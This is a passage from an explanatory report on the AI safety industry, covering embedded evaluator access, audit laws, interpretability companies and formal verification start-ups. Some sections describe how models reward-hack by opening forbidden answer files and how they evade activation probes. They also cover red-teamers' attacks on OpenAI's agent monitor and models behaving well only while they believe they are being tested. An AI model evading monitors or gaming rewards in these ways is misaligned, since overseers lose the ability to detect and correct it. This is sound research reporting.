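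The rule on conversations with staff is much more restrictive. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had ignored a series of warnings from a monitoring system, Apollo couldn't publish this unless it found independent proof or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi. Readers would know that something was missing, but might not know how serious it was.

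OpenAI also controls whom the evaluators can talk to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

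Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Either way, an engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed like this will probably hesitate to raise a concern with Apollo.

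Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, concluded that the assessments were not truly independent because OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi was more positive about the choice of evaluators but agreed that they had much less access than an employee, and pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious gap because Apollo could find that a model behaves well without learning whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if the model had behaved badly.

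Even METR's access at Anthropic has limits. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected such a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. But small teams have found real problems when they had a narrow task. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

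Most of the embedded work has not yet produced public results. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had written such reviews before it had employee-level access. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will probably end around March 2027.

### Laws that create demand for outside tests

The embedded programmes are voluntary, and a developer could end such an arrangement with little legal risk. In September 2026, leading American developers signed an accord at the White House, also voluntary, in which they agreed to use independent external auditors. OpenAI presented its November programme as part of meeting that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

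The European Union puts more pressure on developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators before they release such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Signing is optional but gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

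US state legislators have taken up outside audits in measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The 2025 version of the California bill focused on the auditors. It would require them to enrol with the state before carrying out audits covered by the law, and let the public report them for misconduct. A register would make it easier to find out who audits AI systems, but enrolment alone wouldn't show that an auditor was any good.

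Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments also create demand by making audits a condition of public contracts, with stricter requirements in fields such as defence and health. They warn that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality. Otherwise, developers in Europe may be able to use the exception for those who can't find a qualified evaluator, and elsewhere a legal duty to hire an auditor could mostly benefit the least thorough firms.

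## Interpretability companies and their nonprofit counterparts

Outside testers mostly judge a model by what it does and writes. Interpretability companies sell ways to examine the computation behind that behaviour, which may reveal things the model never writes down. For example, Anthropic researchers trained models to translate Claude's internal activity into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations showed that Claude believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so.

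### From a model's activity to a product

Suppose an airline's chatbot keeps inventing refund rules. An interpretability company might deal with the problem in four steps:

1. It records the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the model computes as it reads and writes. A single layer might produce 4,000 numbers for every word.
2. It breaks the activations down into features, patterns that a person can name, such as "airline policy" or "making up a detail".
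3. It changes a feature and watches what happens. If it turns down "making up a detail" and the chatbot stops inventing rules, the feature probably helps to cause the problem. If nothing changes, the feature may only accompany it.
4. It builds something the airline can use: a debugging tool that traces the fault to particular training examples, a monitor that warns staff when the feature is active, or a changed model.

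In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Eric Ho, gives an example of how interpretability could help with debugging. He recalls that OpenAI's testers thought an overly flattering version of ChatGPT felt "off" before its release, and argues that better tools might have let them trace that impression to a specific change in the model.

A probe is the simplest way to find a feature. The company collects replies with invented rules and replies with real ones, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. The further a new activation lies along that direction, the more likely the chatbot is to be inventing something. Probes take little computation, but they find only features that someone has thought to look for and can label.

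### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each recorded activation from a few items in a long list of features. Training minimises this quantity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

- **x** is the recorded activation.
- **f₁ to fₖ** are the strengths of the k features. The network computes them from x as f = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU turns anything negative into zero.
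- **x̂** is the rebuilt activation, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ + c. Each d is a learned direction of length 1, and c is a learned constant.
- **‖x − x̂‖²** is the squared error, which punishes a bad reconstruction.
- **α** sets the price of using features. A higher α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

The directions have a fixed length because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

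Take an activation with just two numbers, (3, 4), and a list of three features: "French" in the direction (1, 0), "legal" in the direction (0, 1) and "French law" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). With c at zero and α at 0.1, the costs are as follows:

| Explanation of (3, 4) | Squared error | Total strength | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French" at 3 and "legal" at 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| "French law" at 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
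| "French law" at 4.95 | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

The penalty makes the autoencoder use one feature rather than two, as intended. But the last row scores better than the one above it, so the penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate how strong a feature is. Some later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

A more serious problem is that the preferred explanation may be wrong. The model might process "French" and "legal" separately and never use a combined "French law" feature, but the autoencoder would still choose the combined feature because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. The formula ignores what the model does with its activations afterwards. *Control Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that these tools show which features are active but not which ones would change the model's output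 if amplified.

Practical results have also disappointed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. This last problem matters most to a company, because a customer who wants a lie detector can use a simpler method, such as a probe.

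Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to spread that view, argued that it was mostly mistaken. For example, one much-cited neuron responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, and he thinks it detects pointed shapes. In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

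Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer model, is about 90 per cent. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi warns against reading the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautioned that even if each neuron makes sense by itself, several harmless-looking ones could combine into something dangerous, so it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture.

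### Goodfire's founders and products

Goodfire employs MATS alumni but doesn't appear to have come from a research programme, so it serves here as a comparison. Its 2024 announcement of its first $7 million in funding named three senior figures. Ho had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company where Dan Balsam was the founding engineer, and Tom McGrath had started the interpretability team at DeepMind. The announcement doesn't mention a fellowship, university laboratory or nonprofit.

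Apollo's interpretability work has since moved to Goodfire, which announced its own interpretability fellowship in October 2025. A company founded by future Goodfire fellows could therefore count as a spinout even though Goodfire doesn't.

Goodfire's early work was on steering, which means turning features up or down while a model runs. In January 2025 it released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. Three months later it raised $50 million, partly to develop Ember, a platform that gave customers direct access to the features inside a model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation and early partner, used Goodfire's tools to extract biological concepts from Evo 2, its DNA model, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Goodfire's current product, Silico, has versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision.

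Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, Booth reported in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire's backers include Salesforce, whose chief executive co-owns TIME, and Anthropic, which joined the 2025 round. Anthropic therefore owns part of a company that is now studying the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Confidentiality terms can address the risk that information about those models reaches Anthropic, but none of OpenAI's other three evaluators has a known shareholder among OpenAI's main competitors.

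Around the time of the 2026 round, Goodfire also began to promote intentional design, its term for using interpretability to decide what a model learns. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath imagines training a model on maths problems written in pirate-speak. The model gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. Intentional design would let the developer keep the improvement in maths and discard the pirate-speak.

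This plan could be good for business as well as safety. A developer might buy an audit once per model but could use a tool for steering training every day. The plan also makes Goodfire's progress easier to measure, because customers can check whether training produced the behaviour they asked for. McGrath thinks most other interpretability benchmarks lack such a clear connection to results anyone cares about.

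### A reduction in hallucinations

Goodfire first demonstrated the idea on hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, search the web and label the claims in Gemma's answers as true or false. They then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.

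The finished system uses four probes. One finds factual claims as Gemma writes them, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When a claim looks doubtful, the system prompts Gemma to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. The last two probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores serve as rewards in training.

Goodfire's headline result was 58 per cent fewer hallucinations. For every 1,000 that Gemma originally produced, the reduction broke down like this:

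| Result | Hallucinations per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The trained model avoids them in the first place | 100 |
| Corrections in the text prevent later ones | 350 |
| Corrections and withdrawals deal with them directly | 130 |
| They remain | 420 |

So most of the improvement depends on leaving the probes switched on. Without this monitoring, the trained model would achieve a reduction of about 10 per cent. Training accounts for only part of the 58 per cent reduction, since the original Gemma achieved about 31 per cent with the same monitoring and corrections in its text. To reach 58 per cent, Gemma also had to write 32 possible responses to each doubtful claim so that the probes could help choose the best, though dropping this step made only a small difference.

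The monitoring caught 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma failed to deal properly with 42 per cent of those. About 15 per cent of the warnings were false alarms.

Over the first 300 training steps, running the probes cost roughly $3,818, while having Gemini check every response would have cost an estimated $344,064. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so training did not reduce the number of false claims simply by making the model claim less.

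Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary for a wider audience, claims no loss of performance on standard benchmarks. That is true of most of them, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. A bigger weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn to accept it too, and the evaluation wouldn't show the problem.

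### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many safety researchers dislike using interpretability in training at all, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* states the objection that optimising a model against an interpretability method eventually ruins the method, because the model may keep having the same bad thoughts in a form the detector can't read.

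Suppose a model represents "I am cheating" as the activation (2, 0), and a probe's score is the first number. The developer adds a penalty for high scores. The model can reduce its score to zero by no longer cheating, or by representing "I am cheating" as (0, 2) and continuing to cheat. If cheating is rewarded, the second change may earn more. The score is zero in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the model is cheating.

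Goodfire agrees that this happens when developers do the training naively. It mainly addresses the problem by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which processes the text the trained model writes. Representing a thought elsewhere in its activations no longer helps the trained model evade the probe, because the probe isn't run on those activations during training. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original, although that comparison came from a single training run.

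With a frozen copy, the model can still learn to write text that the copy doesn't recognise as cheating. McGrath also suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and keeping a different, more expensive set for testing. He concedes that the most successful methods share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent the test could be.

Goodfire published a much larger set of experiments in November 2026. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised several unwanted behaviours in models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one test, described by Booth, the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training the models learned to look at the answers almost every time, and a probe-based penalty cut this to near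 zero. The effect carried over to chess problems, where models without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time and models with it less than 1 per cent.

The experiments also confirmed the critics' fear. When the researchers let training adjust the activations the probe read, cheating fell, but the original probe became much less reliable. A concept could drift away from the probe, disappear from the layer, or survive as a more complicated pattern that a simple probe couldn't read. The researchers call this "circumvention" to avoid implying that the model means to conceal anything.

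Fel and colleagues recovered the concept in most settings by fitting a new probe after training. The original probe also stayed largely reliable when they prevented training from acting directly on its score. This is progress because it distinguishes a change that defeats one detector from one that removes the information.

But fitting a new probe takes new examples, labelled to show which ones contain the bad behaviour. Labelling is easy when a model opens a forbidden file, because the computer keeps a record. It would be much harder if a model were deceiving its developers in a way nobody had noticed, which is the case the critics worry about most. The tests also used models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

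Another test from November was less encouraging. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes trained on examples from the same task were very good at suppressing cheating, but they prevented evasion completely only when they came from the training runs that the researchers were repeating. In fresh runs of the same task, models could still learn evasive behaviour even when cheating stayed low. A developer relying on this method might have to let a model learn to cheat, build a probe from the results, and start the training again.

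MATS fellows have tried a method that doesn't punish the cheating. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) direct whatever a model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed. They used only small models and simple monitors, so the method is no more proven on frontier models than Goodfire's.

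*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this line of work as normal safety research that nonprofits and Anthropic's fellows also do. Its author doesn't know whether using such methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, and thinks researchers should find out. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but selling the technique is harder to defend until somebody has tested it on misbehaviour the developer couldn't already recognise. Goodfire has more reason than a nonprofit to offer the technique before then.

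### Leap Laboratories and the demand for explanations

Leap Laboratories has a much clearer link to a research programme. Its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, attended MATS in 2022. Before that, she worked at the University of St Andrews while completing a PhD on interpretability methods that work on many kinds of model. According to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*, she and another participant, Matthew Watkins, published "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)" during the programme. SolidGoldMagikarp is one of several strings that made GPT models behave strangely, for example by failing to repeat the string when asked.

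*Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup* describes the company's original plan, a "universal interpretability engine" that would take in any model, preferably with its training data, and explain in readable terms what the model had learned. Leap later released PIZZA, a tool people could try in a notebook. By then, Leap's staff already described their work as using interpretability to speed up scientific discovery.

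Leap's later product, the Discovery Engine, starts with a customer's dataset instead of a model. It trains a model on the data, then uses interpretability to find the patterns the model has learned. Given measurements from a few hundred wheat fields, for instance, the engine might find that a certain soil bacterium helps only when the spring is dry. *The Discovery Engine* claims that the system works hundreds of times faster than manual analysis and needs only hundreds of samples.

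Such a pattern could easily be an accident of the data. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Leap advises researchers to repeat an analysis on different parts of the data, compare several interpretation methods, and try the procedure on artificial data where they already know the right answer. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the engine on five published datasets, but all nine authors worked at Leap. Published data is also a fairly easy test, because earlier researchers have shown that there is something to find.

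Leap chose agricultural biology and materials science as its first markets. A company profile for The AI Conference describes agricultural biology as a large market and a way into pharmaceuticals, which is harder to enter. These reasons are commercial, and safety plays no obvious part in the choice.

Goodfire has moved partly in the same direction, with work on Alzheimer's disease and materials. Scientific customers have an advantage over safety customers because they can test a finding in a laboratory, and a finding that holds up may lead to a product. An explanation of why a chatbot seems honest is harder to check, and its main benefit may be preventing an accident.

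This suggests that demand for interpretability is strongest when the explanation leads to something else the customer wants, but it is weak evidence that safety work can't sell. Rumbelow writes that faster science is what most excites her about AI, so Leap may have changed course out of enthusiasm as much as necessity. Goodfire still sells tools for language models, and its most important customers are hard to identify without revenue figures for each product.

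Companies also seem willing to pay for protection against hallucinations. Resect AI launched in September 2026 with $25 million and a product that monitors and alters a language model's internal activity before the model produces a false statement. GeekWire reports that Resect is aiming at fields such as publishing, finance and health care, has about 30 staff and is based in Washougal, Washington. GeekWire names four co-founders but doesn't connect any of them with a research programme, so Resect competes with the spinouts but isn't known to be one. The article gives no error rates for the product, so its performance can't be compared with Goodfire's published results.

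### Timaeus and the shape of training

Some people at these companies also do research with nonprofit staff. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had co-authors from Apollo, Leap, MATS, METR, Anthropic and several universities. Timaeus and Simplex, two nonprofits started by MATS alumni, work on fundamental questions that most customers would not pay to have answered.

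Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a model during training. One of its main tools is the local learning coefficient, which measures how many nearby settings of the model's parameters work almost as well as the current one. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss, or error, is within ε of the current level, then for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ

Here C is a constant, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The full formula can also include a logarithmic factor. A low λ means there are many ways to get nearly the same performance, which mathematicians treat as a sign of a simpler solution.

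If a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², the best value of w is zero and every w between −√ε and √ε is good enough, so the volume is 2ε^½ and λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the acceptable range 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second. Both models have one parameter, but the second has a lower λ because its optimum is flatter.

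Researchers cannot measure this volume directly in a model with billions of parameters, so they take many small random steps around the current setting and estimate λ from the average rise in loss. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of a small language model into stages. The model first learned which words commonly follow one another, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

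The coefficient can show that something inside a model has changed when the ordinary training results look smooth, but it doesn't show what has changed. A company could perhaps sell it as an early-warning system for training runs. If λ rose sharply, engineers might pause the run and test for new abilities. Customers would have to train their own models and be willing to share the parameters, and few companies meet both conditions. It would also be difficult to charge for a formula that Timaeus has already published.

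Some of Timaeus's ideas have reached Goodfire anyway. In his essay on intentional design, McGrath thanks Daniel Murfet, a mathematician whose work underlies much of Timaeus's approach, and lists a technique called patterning among the methods that inspired Goodfire. Goodfire benefited from this research without having to pay for it, so producing it would be a poor business model for Timaeus.

### Simplex and beliefs about hidden states

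Simplex studies how models represent beliefs about things they can't observe. Suppose somebody secretly picks one of two coins at random, a fair one or one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The chance that it's the biased coin is 50 per cent before any flips, 64 per cent after one head and 76 per cent after two. Someone who sees only the flips would need to keep track of this probability to predict the next one as well as possible.

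A language model is in a similar position because it predicts the next word without direct access to the situation that produced the text. Simplex founders Adam Shai and Paul Riechers and their colleagues tested this comparison in 2024. They trained small models on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the theory predicted that the points for this process would form a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal in the models' activations using a linear map.

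The result is more impressive than a typical labelled feature because the theory predicted it in advance. In another process, the models also represented distinctions that did not affect the next symbol but did affect later ones. Training a model to predict one step ahead can therefore lead it to represent more than that step requires.

Simplex could predict the pattern because its researchers had designed the process. Nobody has a complete list of the hidden states behind ordinary writing, so a bank can't yet use the method to find out what its chatbot believes about a customer. The method might be easier to sell in fields where scientists already have good models of the hidden process, but selling there would take Simplex away from language models and towards the kind of market that Leap chose. For now, Simplex's main product is a theory that others can test, which donors are more likely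 to pay for than customers are.

Timaeus's $160 million grant was slightly more than Goodfire raised in its February round, but other theoretical groups can't count on similar funding. Goodfire has to persuade investors that its methods will earn a large return, whereas Timaeus can spend years on a measure such as the local learning coefficient before finding out whether any developer can use it.

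## Companies that verify code and computing hardware

Verification companies sell results that a customer can check without simply taking the seller's word. Theorem, &Truth and Sequent formally verify programs, while Lucid Computing and TamperSec do compute verification of AI chips. The two businesses have little in common, because a proof about code is mathematics that anyone with the right software can check again, while evidence about a chip depends on physical measurements and on secret keys that somebody could steal.

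### How a proof of code works

A proof about a program starts with a written specification of what the program must do. The proof then shows step by step that the code meets the specification, and a proof checker rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic. Lean, Rocq and HOL4, the systems these companies use, each have such a checker at their core.

Take a function that should sort a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order. But a function that throws the list away and returns an empty one would pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification also needs to require the same elements in the output as in the input, and it has to count repeats, or a function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. For a function f and every list x, the two conditions are:

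1. No number in f(x) is larger than the number after it.
2. Every number appears in f(x) exactly as many times as in x.

One simple way to sort a list is to set the first number aside, sort the rest, and then insert the first number where it belongs. An empty list is already sorted. If the method works for nine numbers, it also works for ten, because it sorts the other nine and then inserts the tenth in the right place. The same argument leads from ten to eleven, and so on. A short proof therefore covers infinitely many lists, which no amount of testing could do. The two conditions don't limit how long the function takes or stop it from sending a copy of the list to a stranger, so somebody has to add conditions for those things if the customer cares about them.

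A language model can write both the code and a proof that the code meets its specification. When the proof checker rejects a proof, the model gets the error message and revises the proof or the code. Nobody has to trust the model or read its proof, because the checker would catch a false step. People still have to read the specification and trust the checker, which is usually a small program.

A failed search for a proof is harder to interpret. Pebblebed's *Logical Intelligence* cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can correctly answer every question about what programs do. If a model can't find a proof, the code may be wrong, or the model may have missed a valid proof.

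Checkers can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a Lean bug from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Users can reduce this risk by running a proof through a second, independently written checker.

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a proven compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions), which took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

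As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes a larger part of the problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs. One method was to attempt an informal proof that the code was correct, and another was ordinary code review. Giving Claude the rule that the code was supposed to follow made more difference than the choice between these two methods. With only the source code, it found 8 of the bugs by attempting a proof and 11 by review. When the researchers supplied the rule as well, it found all 21 by attempting a proof and 20 by review.

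### From small neural networks to ordinary code

The program that runs a chatbot mostly multiplies and adds numbers. A proof could show that it does this correctly, but not that the chatbot is honest. The chatbot's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training produced, so the same program could run an honest model or a deceitful one. There is also no agreed way to write "never deceives the user" as a mathematical condition, whereas the condition for correctly sorting a list takes only two lines.

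Before they founded Theorem, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal tried to prove properties of models' weights, the numbers set by training. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they and their colleagues studied 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Each had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

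The researchers wanted to prove that a model's accuracy was at least a certain figure, using as little computation as possible. Running the model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but that takes about 16.8 million runs when each input has four numbers, and would take about 281 trillion with eight.

They therefore used interpretability to work out how the models worked. Each step up in a number's size multiplied a model's attention to it by about 3.4, and the model copied the number it attended to. This meant that a proof could group many inputs and check only the worst case in each group.

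| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the way the model's parts combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what the parts do | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement based on that understanding | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the researchers don't understand. Small errors that mostly cancel out in practice have to be treated as if they could all add up. In one case, the limit Gross and colleagues could prove on such an error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself. Their models had only one layer. In a deeper model, if the worst-case error doubled at every layer, an error of one millionth could grow to about 1,000 after 30 layers. Gross and colleagues identified this compounding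 as a key challenge but did not solve it.

MATS counts Theorem among its alumni's start-ups, but the paper credits other programmes. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began, funded the project. A Cambridge programme called MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students) brought some of its authors together, and two other research centres hosted some of them. Theorem would probably count as a spinout even without MATS, since its founders had worked together on nonprofit-funded research.

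### What Theorem sells

Theorem builds tools that check software written by AI. Gross did this kind of work by hand during his PhD at MIT, working on verified cryptography that now helps protect web connections. He told VentureBeat that the project took about fifteen person-years. The company went through Y Combinator in spring 2025 and had four employees when it raised $6 million in seed funding, which StartupIntros dates to January 2026.

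The system puts more effort into checking the more important parts of a program, an approach that Gross calls "fractional proof decomposition". This presumably leaves weaker guarantees for the other parts. Gross says the system caught a bug that testing at Anthropic had missed.

One Theorem customer had a 1,500-page specification and an old data-reading program that crashed, leaked memory and handled only 10 megabits a second. Theorem's system wrote 16,000 lines of new code that ran at a gigabit a second, and the customer deployed the code without reading it. The customer relied on a few hundred lines of executable specification that condensed the 1,500 pages, and on a tool that compared the new code's behaviour with what it should do. If the condensed version left out a rule, the comparison might not have revealed the omission. VentureBeat doesn't name the customer or report an outside check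 of the result.

Theorem also used AI to translate 1,276 problems from Rocq to Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. It estimates that this would have taken 2.7 person-years by hand.

A joint project with Anthropic in autumn 2026 was much larger. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude wrote specifications based on existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it breaks. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points (functions that other software can call) in 123 open-source libraries wouldn't crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Rocq checked them.

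The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so fuzz testing was unlikely to find it. Claude also fixed bugs and proved that the repaired code was correct.

The guarantees are fairly narrow. A program could satisfy a specification about crashes and still decompress a file incorrectly. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. Most servers and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't automatically apply to the versions people run.

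Theorem now works on a very different problem from the one in the 2024 paper. None of these results involves a model's internals, and a proof that an image decoder won't crash gives no evidence about the aims of the AI that wrote it. The founders have carried over their skill with proofs and their interest in getting the most assurance out of limited computation, but not the interpretability work.

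Theorem's new work still has a plausible use in AI safety. If people can't establish that an AI is trustworthy, they can ask it to prove things about its output. Apollo's research with OpenAI suggested that a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. A proof covers every input that meets its conditions, so code that misbehaves only after deployment couldn't pass if the specification ruled out the misbehaviour. But this only works for products with exact specifications, which nobody can write for honest medical advice or a fair summary of a meeting.

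Commercial pressure may have had little to do with the change of subject, and a nonprofit with the same founders might have made the same choice. The 2024 paper ended with an obstacle that nobody knew how to remove, while better language models were making proofs of ordinary code easier to produce every few months.

### &Truth and Sequent

Theorem has raised far less than its newest American competitor, though it has more finished work to show.

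| | Theorem | &Truth | Sequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' earlier research | Proofs about small neural networks; verified cryptography | Automated reasoning at Stanford; program verification at the National University of Singapore | A verified compiler; AI safety at Google DeepMind |
| Money raised | $6m | $70m | $2.2m |
| Proof system | Rocq and Lean | Lean | HOL4 |
| Customers | Unnamed companies in AI research, chip design and GPU computing | None announced at launch | Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange |

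&Truth is a public benefit corporation with offices in Palo Alto and Singapore. It had no public product when it announced itself on 29 October 2026, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. The company described its backers as AI safety and venture capital leaders, but Kim (2026) reported in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that it didn't name them or disclose its valuation.

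Two of &Truth's three founders are professors. Clark Barrett directs Stanford's Center for Automated Reasoning and leads the project behind cvc5, a tool that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Barrett said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon's systems call cvc5 billions of times a day. Ilya Sergey founded the VERSE Lab in Singapore. The third founder, Chris Hsu, comes from finance. &Truth is clearly a university spinout, but it is a borderline case among companies from AI safety programmes because its launch material traces it to research on automated reasoning and program proofs rather than to AI safety research.

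The company says AI already makes verification at least 100 times faster, and that its own tools make it another 100 times faster. Together, these would reduce a year's work to less than an hour. The gain was smaller in Sergey's own research. Slides published by Lean (2026) describe how he used Claude to verify part of Move, a programming language for digital contracts. He finished 39,000 lines in 27 working days and estimated that the work would have taken five or six months without AI, or four to five times as long. Claude did the routine parts, but Sergey still had to devise new lines of argument.

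Other work has gone much faster. Inc. Russia reports that a researcher who joined &Truth in August had worked with colleagues on an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day, for under $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months, or several hundred times as much working time. The gain evidently varies widely between projects, and neither example measures the tools that &Truth now plans to sell.

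&Truth is building on CSLib, a shared library of computer science in Lean. *CSLib* (2026) compares the project to Mathlib, the library that made Lean useful to mathematicians. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main designers, has joined the company as "Chief Lean Officer". He is keeping his role at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean (Ullrich, 2026). Several competitors also depend on Lean, and his two roles could give &Truth early knowledge of changes to it, although Lean is open source and anyone can inspect the code.

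The company also plans what it calls a specification factory, to turn business requirements into formal specifications. A proof checker can't verify this step. A model might misread a requirement, then write a specification, a program and a proof that all contain the same mistake, and the checker would accept them. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can create a false sense of security. Will Wilson of Antithesis, which sells software testing, says his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the code by testing it. He has a competing product to sell, but his experience is still relevant to anyone thinking of giving up tests.

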